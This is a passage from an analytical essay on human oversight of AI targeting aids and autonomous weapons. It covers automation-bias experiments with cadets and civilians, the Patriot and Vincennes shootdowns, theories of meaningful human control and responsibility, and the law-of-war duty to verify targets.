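In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) dealt with part of this problem by looking separately at the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. They ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the civilians did so in 9.0%.

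Those percentages understate how often both groups followed wrong advice, because they include the rounds, about half of the total, in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for factors such as age, practice scores and knowledge of AI.

These figures leave out mistakes that the person and the machine both made. Judging by the number of rounds, the analysis seems to include those in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer. Cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right. If they did equally well in the easier test rounds, they would have started with the wrong answer 23% of the time, and wrong advice would then have confirmed it. Adding the 8% who changed a right answer to a wrong one gives about 31%. The same rough calculation gives 66% for the civilians.

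The 31% figure is more relevant to an officer approving targets. It means the officer would catch about seven in ten wrong recommendations, and most of the misses would come from ordinary misidentification rather than deference to the machine. If the officer in the invented district rejected seven in ten false matches and no real launchers, the share of attacks on launchers would rise from 32% to 61%. Review would be a useful safeguard, but 39% of the remaining attacks would still hit other vehicles.

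Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not reduce algorithm aversion. This conclusion is less convincing, because the 45% probably includes many people who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change. Only about half of the advice was correct, so 45% of all rounds would otherwise mean that people rejected nine in ten correct recommendations.

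The cadets did use information about the adviser sensibly, changing their answers nearly twice as often when told that it had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. West Point's training may explain this difference, but the experiment cannot establish that, because the cadets also differed from the civilians in nationality, skill at the task and when they took the survey. The cadets were also still students rather than officers who had approved targets in a war.

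### Trusting a robot about a simulated strike

People deferred far more in two experiments in which they decided whether to kill. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight aerial images in succession, each for 0.65 seconds. Each image had a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. Nobody told them whether they had been right.

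| Result | University sample (135 people) | Online sample (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision on whether to fire when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot disagreed with people in half of the trials, and they almost never changed their answer when it agreed, so accuracy over the whole task fell by roughly half as much as the table suggests. That is still a large loss from advice that contained no information.

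How much this counts against the participants depends on what they could have known. If there are only two possible answers and neither the person nor the adviser has other evidence, whichever is usually more accurate is more likely to be right when they disagree, so it is reasonable to defer to a better adviser. In the online experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 on a five-point scale and their own at 2.85. Their mistake was to assume the robot was better without seeing any evidence that it was, even though it had introduced itself as fallible.

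The robot's appearance mattered little. People deferred about as much to a projection as to a life-sized machine, and only slightly less to a plain device that displayed text than to a humanlike figure. Their confidence in their own initial answers mattered more. In the university sample, people who kept their answer had initially rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it.

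The results probably differed from those of the aircraft experiment because people had less evidence to check. In the easier aircraft rounds, they could see enough to work out the answer. In the strike experiment, the symbol had disappeared, so they couldn't check it by looking at the image again. An officer who can replay the drone video is in a position closer to the easier aircraft rounds, while one who sees only a written summary is closer to the strike experiment. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this comparison suggests an explanation but doesn't prove it.

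### Advice about whose lives to protect

Approving a strike can involve choosing between risks to soldiers and risks to civilians, as well as judging what the target is. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied such a choice with 62 US military cadets who worked for three months with either a human or a robot adviser in a command simulation. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which saving more civilians meant losing more soldiers and more lives overall. They chose among five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians.

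The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty cadets changed their choice, 20 of the 41 with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human one. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and 28 of the 30 changed again. Sixteen ended with their original choice.

The robot and the human appeared to influence cadets almost equally, but with groups this small the true difference could be 25 percentage points in either direction. No group answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because someone asked them again. The experiment does show that a long working relationship did not make cadets immune to a machine's advice. It also suggests that the last advice given may have more influence, which matters if software presents its recommendation just before the officer approves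 a strike.

The results for military users are somewhat less discouraging in the more recent experiments, where the West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians did. But all these studies of military judgment used scripted or random advice. A current AI model might be right far more often, but it might also produce persuasive arguments for a wrong target, so officers using one could do better or worse than these participants.

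### The Patriot shootdowns

Trained crews have followed wrong identifications by automated systems in war. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen, after the system mistook each aircraft for a missile. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment meant to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They describe human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. Units' established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the problem worse.

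Automation bias in individual operators is therefore only part of the explanation. If a unit's procedures require its crew to rely on the automatic setting, an operator who does so is following orders. Kahn and colleagues place the fault with the organisation whenever procedures require more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy justifies. Training operators to be more sceptical would do little good if the procedures stayed the same.

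Even a very accurate system can raise many false alarms if friendly aircraft far outnumber hostile missiles. A crew trained mainly on genuine attacks may still expect nearly every alarm to be real.

Two accidents cannot show how often crews fail, because a failure rate also depends on how many false alarms other crews recognised in time. Air defence disasters can also come from trusting a machine too little. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. A rule that only encouraged operators to doubt their computers could make such accidents more likely.

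### Has control of air defences become meaningless?

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, see the Patriot accidents as part of a wider problem. They catalogued automated features in 28 air defence systems and examined four systems, including the Patriot and the one on the *Vincennes*, that were involved in shooting down civilian or friendly military aircraft. They conclude that human control has become meaningless in some targeting decisions.

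They mean that operators cannot deliberate properly, because the systems work too fast, the tasks are too complex, and the demands on operators are too great. They also mean that human control has shrunk over decades, as armed forces handed over one task after another and turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors. The operator's remaining role is small but "impossibly complex", because it consists of noticing the rare occasion when a fast and usually reliable machine is wrong.

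Bode and Watts argue that this practice has led armed forces to treat a reduced human role as appropriate without ever openly deciding that it is. They think this unspoken norm may undermine attempts to write stronger human control into a treaty. US policy offers some support, since many supervised weapons that defend ships and bases are exempt from senior review. However, the speed of an incoming missile could also explain the exemption. The precedent is most worrying if armed forces extend it to attacks that leave time to think, such as a strike on a parked truck.

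"Meaningless" is too strong a description of human supervision in air defence generally. The four cases examined in detail all ended in disaster, so they show how supervision can fail but not how often it works. A list of automated features doesn't show that either. Bode and Watts want states to open their operating practices to scrutiny, which would help settle the question because only the armed forces know how often operators have stopped a wrong engagement.

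Their conditions for meaningful control are easier to test. An operator must understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, and know enough about the situation. The operator must also be able to scrutinise the machine's choice rather than simply trust it, and to abort the attack. Participants in the robot experiment had almost none of the knowledge these conditions require. They did not know how the robot reached its view or how often it was wrong, and they had no evidence left to examine. They were completely free to overrule the robot but still gave way most of the time.

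### Training

In the West Point study, cadets accepted wrong advice less than half as often as comparable civilians. This is the best evidence here that military education might help, but nobody randomly assigned people to attend the academy, so the gap may reflect other differences between the groups. The nine-country experiment suggests that a little education could backfire. If reliance on AI peaks among people with moderate knowledge, a one-day course that explains what the software can do, without showing where it fails, might make officers trust it more.

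Practice with failures is probably more useful. None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis gave participants such practice, so their results may exaggerate how badly a well-prepared crew would do. Practice may also need to continue after the software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

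Armed forces can still be better off with more accurate software, even if it makes officers less careful. Suppose one program makes 10 wrong recommendations in 100 and officers catch 7, so 3 get through. A better program makes only 2, but the officers have grown complacent and catch neither. Fewer wrong targets get through, although the officers' approval no longer prevents any errors. Testing officers with planted errors would also give them a reason to keep checking.

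Training cannot make up for evidence that is missing from the screen. Bode and Watts call stringent training necessary but "not a panacea". The results from air traffic controllers support this view, since experienced professionals still performed worse when their automation was imperfect.

### Interface design

The targeting simulation by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman gives designers a reason to show information before, or instead of, a recommendation. In case C, the software could display all the vehicles that resemble a launcher, with the original images, and let the officer choose. This would take longer, and the software would still determine which vehicles appear, but the officer would have to form a judgment rather than just look for a reason to disagree.

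Explanations are a less reliable remedy. According to research that Kahn and colleagues summarise, the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The explanation "launcher identified from tube-shaped structures" sounds informative, but a system could give the same explanation after mistaking a lorry carrying pipes for a launcher.

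Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring people to think before they see a recommendation, or showing it only when they ask. Such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but they may not do so in strike decisions. In the strike experiments, participants committed to an answer before the robot gave its own, and most still abandoned it when the robot disagreed.

An independent first answer is more valuable if a disagreement stops the attack. Suppose an officer is right 72% of the time and the software 90%, that they make mistakes independently, and that launchers and lorries are equally common. If the force attacks whenever the software identifies a launcher, 10% of its attacks hit lorries. If it attacks only when both identify a launcher, the share falls to about 4%. But the officer and the software disagree about 32% of vehicles, and each of those needs another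 look. The benefit shrinks if the same features mislead them both.

Using targeting software may gradually make an officer's judgment less independent. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports a non-military experiment in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. If targeting software has the same effect, having officers occasionally work without it may not restore their own judgment. A safer second opinion might come from someone who identifies vehicles from raw images and has not spent months looking at the software's labels.

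### Time to decide

The experiments support giving people more time as a remedy only under certain conditions. In the nine-country study, participants changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds had both tighter time limits and more obscured aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unknown. In the strike experiments, participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked but still deferred to a random adviser.

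Extra time helps mainly if the officer can use it to obtain evidence. Two minutes are much more useful for getting another drone pass or calling the analyst who wrote the original report than for rereading the same summary. The reported 20-second reviews of people marked as targets would have left little time for another drone pass or a call. A force that adds drones without adding operators will also reduce the time available for each review.

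When a missile is incoming, operators may have no extra time to check the target. Commanders then have to do most of the checking before the alarm, by deciding when a battery may use its automatic settings, keeping friendly aircraft away from it, and testing its identification equipment. An operator with seconds left can still stop an obvious mistake, but cannot investigate why the system has labelled a returning friendly aircraft as a missile.

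## Why does it matter for human control who picks the target?

Experiments on automation bias measure how often people catch a machine's mistakes. If machines eventually made fewer mistakes than any officer, some people would see no reason for an officer to choose the launcher as the target. Others would still object to a weapon choosing it without a human, because they disagree with the first group about what human control is for.

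### The origins of meaningful human control

Much of this debate uses the phrase "meaningful human control", meaning real, not merely formal, control over the use of force. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase to a 2013 report by Article 36 on autonomy in British weapons and note that it had become a central theme of the Geneva talks by 2014. Article 36 wanted the law to require such control over individual attacks, which is stricter than requiring control over a mission. A commander who sends a weapon to search a valley all afternoon controls the mission but may not control any of the individual attacks.

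Many governments took an interest in the idea of meaningful human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, explain that people can understand the phrase without technical knowledge, and that its vagueness helped governments with different aims talk to one another. Governments could also discuss how much control a weapon needs without first agreeing on which weapons are autonomous. But even supporters of the requirement disagreed about what it demanded.

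### Responding to reasons and tracing back to a person

One answer comes from philosophical work on when people are responsible for their everyday actions. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Under this theory, people control an action if the way they decide on it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia may see a good reason to go outside and help a stranger but be too afraid to act on it. Someone who has been brainwashed does respond to reasons, but the reasons are another person's.

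Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon and the people around it as a single decision-making system, and they set two conditions for meaningful control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. To test this, one asks what would have happened if the facts had been different. Their example is a program that seemed to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies perfectly. It had actually learned to detect snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

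The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the weapon to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This person need not be the operator or act at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but their responsibility traces back to the choice to drink. Similarly, control over a weapon can lie with someone who sent it hours earlier.

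In case A, the tracking test is whether the operator would still have fired if the vehicle had been a lorry. With a clear video feed, the operator probably would not have, so the strike responds to the fact that matters most. But a missile that has locked on would still hit the launcher if a bus pulled up beside it. Execution autonomy can therefore fail the tracking condition too, although little is likely to change during a flight of a few seconds.

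In case B, the weapon has to do the responding. If its software identifies targets by a row of tubes, the weapon will attack a lorry carrying drainpipes, much as the program would have classified the husky as a wolf. Tracing requires somebody to know this about the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon's list of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, the enemy's ability to tamper with its software, and the staff's ability to deactivate it at once. They doubt that commanders can assess all this merely because official procedures require it.

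In case C, the officer is part of the arrangement, so the strike passes the tracking test if the officer would have rejected a lorry. The officer would probably have done so after ordering another drone pass, but probably not after spending only 20 seconds on a written summary.

Neither condition specifies who must pick the target, so a highly autonomous weapon could in principle satisfy both. On this account, the choice of target matters because many of the relevant reasons bear on it, such as whether the vehicle is military and who is standing nearby. Having a person make that choice is often a good way to meet the conditions, but a strike that an officer approved could still fail both.

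The theory also implies that a commander who knows a weapon cannot tell soldiers from civilians, and uses it for a deliberately unlawful attack, has meaningful control over it. This may seem odd, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept it because they regard control as necessary but not sufficient for a weapon to behave acceptably. The commander is plainly guilty, as one would expect if control goes with responsibility.

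### Three roles for a person

Amoroso and Tamburrini start instead from the main objections to autonomous weapons and derive three roles that people must keep. The first is "fail-safe actor", someone who prevents a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians. Machine-learning systems can make mistakes that a person would easily avoid. Testers have made image-recognition software mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A weapon could therefore make fewer mistakes than soldiers overall and still make some that any soldier would have avoided.

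The second role is "accountability attractor", someone a court can hold responsible if an attack by the weapon is illegal. The third is "moral agency enactor", meaning that a being capable of moral judgment, rather than a machine, makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

Better machines could weaken the case for having a human catch errors, for example if a second sensor caught the errors of the first. They could not take over the human's role as a moral agent without becoming moral agents themselves. People who value human control mainly for safety should therefore be willing to revise their view as the technology improves, but better technology gives no reason to do so to those who value human control as an exercise of moral agency.

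Here is how both theories apply to the three attacks.

| Requirement | Case A: operator picks | Case B: weapon searches | Case C: software recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strike responds to the relevant reasons | At launch, but not to later changes | As far as the target profile captures them | If the officer would reject a wrong recommendation |
| It traces to a person who understands the weapon | Operator | Commander, if aware of how often the weapon errs in that area | Officer, if aware of the software's limits |
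| Someone can prevent a failure | Operator, before launch | Nobody after launch, without a link | Officer, given time and evidence |
| Someone can answer for the strike | Operator | Commander, for sending the weapon | Officer, at least formally |
| A moral agent decides about this target | Operator | Nobody, since the commander chose only a category | Officer, if approval involves a judgment |

### The argument that all weapon autonomy is execution

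The last row distinguishes choosing a category from deciding about a target, a distinction that some governments and lawyers reject. Israel told the Geneva talks in 2018 that people should not regard autonomous weapons as "deciding" anything, because humans always make the decisions. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quote this statement alongside a Dutch definition in which the weapon selects and engages targets "following a human decision to deploy" it.

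An autonomous weapon may follow a rule such as "if the camera image matches the stored image with a probability above 95%, fire; otherwise keep searching". The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that such a weapon decides nothing. In his view, the people who set the rule have decided to kill, and the weapon executes their decision. If he is right, every weapon has only execution autonomy, and case B differs from case A only in that the order is more general.

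Heller is right that the weapon does not deliberate, but the distinction does not depend on deliberation. A roulette wheel determines who wins without deliberating. The casino writes the rules and an employee spins the wheel, but nobody at the casino chooses the winner. Similarly, people can write all of a weapon's rules without choosing the truck it hits.

In a 2018 reply quoted by Heller, the Red Cross similarly argued that someone who does not know which vehicle the weapon will hit, or exactly where and when, is not applying an intention to each attack.

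This reply is strongest when the weapon makes a mistake. The commander in case B means "attack the launchers in this valley", but the weapon follows the instruction "attack whatever scores above 0.90". The two instructions have the same result as long as every match is a launcher. If the weapon hits a lorry carrying drainpipes, it has followed its program, but nobody decided to attack that lorry. An operator in case A can also mistake a lorry for a launcher, but only after looking at it and judging it to be one.

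Heller answers that armed forces have long attacked without a specific target in mind, and without ethical objection. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, seeks any submarine within range after a helicopter drops it on a sonar contact. During the Cold War, the US CAPTOR mine listened for Soviet submarines and fired a torpedo at any that came close enough. Soldiers also fire at suspected positions to make the enemy reveal itself, and gunners shell whole areas.

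These precedents show that attacks on a general class or area are not new, but they are weaker evidence that such attacks raise no special problem. The torpedo and the mine worked underwater, where there are no lorries that could be mistaken for targets. Unlike the commander in case B, gunners choose where and when to fire, so they can ask beforehand who is there.

The Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile, also counts against Heller's claim. Heller lists it among ordinary modern weapons that nobody considers an affront to human dignity, but in one mode it searches for targets inside a "kill box" that an operator has designated. Amoroso and Tamburrini see a "missing link" here between the operator's decision and the choice of vehicle, though they call it a borderline case. They contrast it with a salvo of missiles that an operator fires at a particular line of tanks. Those missiles may coordinate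 to avoid hitting the same tank, but the order is so precise that the choice clearly belongs to the operator.

An earlier version of the Brimstone missile worked only in autonomous mode, in which a person chooses a class of vehicles and the missile selects which one to hit. The rules of engagement in Afghanistan didn't allow this, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person select the target with a laser. At least one experienced armed force therefore saw a meaningful difference between a person choosing a specific vehicle and choosing only a class of vehicles.

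Heller's challenge does succeed when a commander knows that the valley contains only one launcher and nothing else that resembles it, because the general order then determines the particular target.

### Does a single decision exist?

Another objection is that choosing a target matters, but no one makes the choice at a particular moment. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) draws on conversations with more than fifty military practitioners, including intelligence officers, legal advisers and commanders. According to Ekelhof, armed forces spread responsibility for critical decisions across the whole targeting process, from the political approval of target sets to the crew's final check. Some practitioners estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90% of targeting. Ekelhof argues that debates about the weapon alone cover only a small part of this process.

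Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, illustrates the point with an air raid that Ekelhof describes. A pilot flies to attack a military compound on a night of thick cloud and heavy rain. Other people have already chosen the compound, supplied its coordinates, recommended the bombs and estimated the harm to civilians. The pilot cannot see the compound and relies on the onboard systems and the earlier planning. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bombs, the pilot authorises the release, and the bombs steer themselves by GPS. This attack would satisfy a rule that required only that a person be involved at the moment of attack, even though the pilot knows almost nothing about what the bombs will hit.

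The raid is a good argument against judging human control by the last person in the chain, but a weaker one against distinguishing between deciding and executing. Before the raid, people examined this particular compound, including what it was for and who might be nearby. However many people handled the decision, it was still about one compound. In case B, the commander, the lawyers and the programmers may all have worked carefully on the category, the profile and the area, but none of them has examined the truck.

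A requirement for human control can therefore allow the work to be divided. It could require that, at any point in the process, at least one person judged the particular object on evidence beyond a machine's label. The pilot's raid would meet this requirement, but case B would not. Whether case C met it would depend on what the officer, or an earlier analyst, had examined.

Some governments and lawyers think good planning is enough without any such judgment. The lawyer Mark Roorda argues that an autonomous weapon remains under human control if commanders follow NATO's targeting procedures, because they will then use it only where it behaves as they intend. He holds them responsible if they use it elsewhere. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not require a person close to the attack in space or time, but they object that following a procedure does not guarantee that anyone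 understands the weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that a similar Dutch position may work for targets that planners have already mapped but not for targets of opportunity, and that conditions can change while a weapon loiters.

Planning can reduce the risk by keeping the weapon away from people. Article 36 warns in a 2019 paper that this can shift the burden of proof. Once a force declares an area a danger zone, people who remain there may have to show that they are not targets, when it should be up to the attacker to show that they are. A family that could not leave the valley would be in danger partly because others assumed it had left.

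### Umbrello's two levels

Umbrello tries to combine Ekelhof's view with that of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. At the operational level, an armed force controls a weapon through planning, briefings and rules, and different people control different parts of the process. At the design level, engineers and users need to ensure that the weapon responds to the relevant reasons and that its behaviour traces back to people. Umbrello argues that looking at only one level misses much of what control involves. He thinks the idea of "full" autonomy becomes unproblematic when both levels are considered, because military planning constrains a weapon before launch, as it constrains a soldier.

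Separating the levels helps to identify what has gone wrong. If a weapon mistakes drainpipes for rockets, careful planners can still use it fairly safely in an empty valley, so they have operational control over a badly designed weapon. If other planners send a much better weapon to a motorway at rush hour, the fault is in their planning.

The conclusion about full autonomy is more doubtful. Umbrello treats the armed force as an agent in its own right, but the tracing condition requires an individual who understands both the weapon and their own responsibility for it. An organisation can follow every procedure without having such a person in it. Planning also constrains a soldier and a weapon differently, because a soldier ordered to attack launchers can notice that a truck is carrying pipes, even if nobody mentioned pipes in the briefing.

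In Ekelhof's account of the targeting process, software with no weapon attached may affect the choice of target even more than an autonomous weapon does. She describes a US intelligence project to find mobile missile launchers and alert analysts when one changes from a benign to a threatening posture. Someone first has to teach the program what "normal" looks like. Analysts may then never examine a launcher that the program classifies as normal, and may see a harmless one as a threat because the program flagged it. Such software can also give people a better picture of the battlefield, so Ekelhof does not conclude that it must reduce human control. But it can weaken human judgment about a particular vehicle even when the weapon and the officer's formal authority stay the same.

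### The responsibility gap

Suppose the weapon in case B kills the driver of a pipe lorry. If a soldier had deliberately killed the driver, a court could convict the soldier of a war crime. A court cannot punish the weapon, and the people behind it may all have a defence. The commander did not expect the mistake, the programmer did not choose the valley, and the officials who approved the weapon could not test it in every situation. If nobody meets the conditions for responsibility, there is a responsibility gap.

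Amoroso and Tamburrini do not think state compensation would fill this gap, because it repairs some of the damage but does not condemn what a person did, as a criminal conviction does. They argue that individual criminal responsibility will do less to restrain violence as weapons make more of the targeting decisions.

Heller replies that the same gap exists without autonomous weapons. A soldier who attacks an ambulance in the honest belief that it is a tank has not committed a war crime either. On this view, the important question is whether autonomous weapons cause more deaths that no one can be punished for than soldiers do. Suppose soldiers hit 5 civilian vehicles in every 100 attacks through honest mistakes, and an autonomous weapon hits 2. Soldiers would then hit 3 more civilian vehicles than the weapon, and no court could convict anyone for any of the 5.

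The reply works less well for deliberate or reckless misuse. A commander could set a very low match threshold, expecting the weapon to hit civilians, and then blame the software. Heller points out that orders and programming leave records in a machine, which may make such conduct easier to prove. That is plausible if investigators can get those records, but the armed force that used the weapon usually holds them.

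Two similar examples show the disagreement. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will handle them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No single person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so there is a gap. In Heller's example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones. The officer who activates it doesn't know about this weakness, but the programmer does, and Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime.

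Heller's solution is legally doubtful, because aiding and abetting normally requires that someone else commit a crime, and the officer in the example did not. But it shows that dividing the work among many people does not necessarily protect them all, since each additional person might have known of the danger. Whether a gap arises depends on what each of them knew and had a duty to pass on. An armed force can partly settle this in advance.

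Execution autonomy can create a responsibility gap too. If a missile's lock slips from the launcher to a bus, nobody intended to hit the bus. But investigators can establish that the missile malfunctioned by comparing the bus with the vehicle the operator picked. In case B the operator didn't pick a specific vehicle, so it is harder to tell a malfunction from a careless order.

Approved recommendations create almost the opposite problem. In case C, a named officer approved the order but may have had only 20 seconds and a misleading summary. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that it is unfair to hold someone responsible who lacked the relevant knowledge and capacity, and that doing so may also fail in court. Article 36 makes the same point about fairness. An approval step can therefore formally close the responsibility gap by blaming the person with the least information.

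### The dignity argument

According to the dignity argument, letting a machine choose which people to kill wrongs those people, even if the machine never makes a mistake. Taddeo and Blanchard explain that the argument concerns the process that leads to a death, so better technology does not answer it. Robert Sparrow, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, holds that even enemies in war must acknowledge one another as persons. Sparrow argues that when a weapon launches an attack by itself, in a fundamental sense nobody has decided whether the target should live or die.

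Article 36 adds that people who may lawfully attack can still choose not to. Heller gives an example from the Second World War. British soldiers at Anzio in Italy saw a German soldier enjoying the spring weather, having forgotten to take cover, and decided to scare him away instead of shooting. Their sergeant was annoyed because the man's comrades would now learn where the British trenches were. An operator in case A could spare someone in this way, and so could an officer in case C if the screen showed what the person was doing. Nobody could do so in case B, because nobody knows that a particular person is there.

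Heller criticises the dignity argument on several grounds. Mercy of this kind is uncommon, and a soldier who is spared may kill someone the next day. More importantly, many accepted ways of fighting are just as impersonal. The crew of a bomber at 25,000 feet does not see the people below as individuals. In "signature strikes", drone operators attack groups of men whose behaviour fits a pattern, without knowing who they are. Victims of a distant missile cannot tell whether a person or a machine chose them, and some might prefer a machine to a soldier who hated them.

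The comparison with bombers and drones shows that a human choice does not guarantee respect for the person killed. But it refutes the dignity argument only for people who accept those methods. Article 36 objects at least to signature strikes, because the categories used to choose targets can deny civilian men of military age the protection that other civilians receive. The same objection applies equally to software that recommends people for attack, because the unfairness comes from the profile.

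Heller's harder criticism is that the dignity argument would forbid autonomous weapons even if they saved lives. Suppose soldiers would kill 30 civilians in an operation and autonomous weapons would kill 10. Anyone who insists on soldiers accepts 20 more civilian deaths for the sake of how the targets die. Sparrow concedes that fewer civilian deaths would be a strong reason to use the weapons, whatever other ethical concerns they raise. The dignity argument is therefore more convincing as a reason to prefer human choice when expected harm is similar than as a case for an absolute ban.

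Of the main objections, this one follows the distinction between deciding and executing most closely. It does not count against a missile that homes in on a person an operator has watched and chosen. Nor does it apply directly to a weapon that shoots down incoming missiles or destroys an empty truck. It does apply when an officer approves a machine's recommendation but barely considers the person, as in the reported checks of people marked by Israel's Lavender system, which often consisted of confirming that the target was a man.

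### Which human should be in control?

Heller's more general complaint is that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps calm. In one experiment that Heller cites, trained naval air defence officers judged how threatening approaching aircraft were in six simulated 18-minute scenarios. The officers ignored how common each kind of aircraft was, took little account of how reliable their sources were, and gave more weight to evidence that supported their conclusions. Experienced officers did no better than trainees.

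Heller concludes that people should exercise their judgment earlier, through what he calls "meaningful human certification". Programmers and commanders would make the important decisions before the fighting, when fear, fatigue and time pressure distort their thinking less. The weapon would then select targets without a person supervising each attack.

This proposal is a useful reminder that a later human decision is not always better. But someone who decides earlier knows less about the particular target. Certification might establish how often a detector mistakes lorries for launchers, but not how many lorries will be on the road when the weapon is used. People can also catch different errors at each stage. Engineers with months to test a weapon can discover that it confuses pipes with rockets, while an operator watching the road can see that a particular lorry is delivering pipes.

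## What does the law of war require a person to judge?

Heller's proposal to certify weapons before fighting begins assumes that people can make the important judgments without knowing the particular target. Whether this is lawful depends on what the law of war requires an attacker to establish, and when.

The law of war protects civilians during attacks mainly through three sets of rules. Distinction means that an attacker may aim only at combatants, military objectives and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as checking the target, choosing a less harmful weapon and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. All three are in Additional Protocol I, a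 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

A rocket launcher is a military objective by nature. Other objects become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use, as when troops move into a hotel, and only if attacking them would offer a definite military advantage at the time. A lorry carrying drainpipes would become a lawful target if the enemy loaded it with rockets. It would normally stop being one after the enemy unloaded the rockets and gave the lorry back, though it might look the same to a camera throughout.

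### The duty to verify a target

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of the protocol requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do "everything feasible" to check first that the target is a military objective and that no other rule protects it. Sari notes that this duty is also customary law, so it binds states that have not joined the protocol, such as the United States. When states negotiated the article, Switzerland and Austria thought it could apply only to senior commanders. The British military manual now extends the duty to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative, because it applies to anyone with any discretion over the attack. The officer in case C has that discretion.

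Attackers must do what is feasible to identify their targets properly, but the law does not require them to be right. The negotiators rejected a draft that would have required attackers to "ensure" proper identification, because that seemed unrealistic in war. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the danger to troops who would have to collect more information and the other demands on reconnaissance aircraft.

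The article doesn't specify how certain an attacker must be, and Sari finds that national standards differ. Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires a good-faith belief, which rules out "mere speculation". Sari thinks there is no fixed threshold, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the danger of misidentifying the target.

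In the invented district of 5 launchers and 1,000 other vehicles, only about a third of the detector's matches were correct, so a match alone would fail even Norway's test. To pass it, the detector would have to produce fewer false matches than its 4.75 correct ones, which means mistaking less than 0.475% of the other vehicles for launchers instead of 1%. If "reasonable certainty" meant 95%, an arbitrary figure, the limit would be 0.025%.

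### The four parts of verification

Sari divides verification into four parts. For the launcher, they would look like this:

1. **Gathering information.** A drone photographs a truck, and staff collect other reports about it and its surroundings.
2. **Assessing its reliability.** Someone checks how old the photograph is, where the reports came from and whether the truck could be a decoy.
3. **Classifying the target in law.** Someone concludes that the truck is an enemy launcher, that launchers are military objectives, and that no rule forbids attacking this one.
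4. **Confirming the individual object.** Someone establishes that the truck about to be hit is the one that the other three parts were about.

The last part, which Sari calls individuation, is the most important for autonomous weapons. The article refers to "the objectives to be attacked", not to types of objective, and a Red Cross draft from 1958 already required attackers to make sure targets were "duly identified". Courts have taken a similar approach. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, the appeals judges looked at who was targeted in each incident and refused to assess attacks by the character of the zones where they took place.

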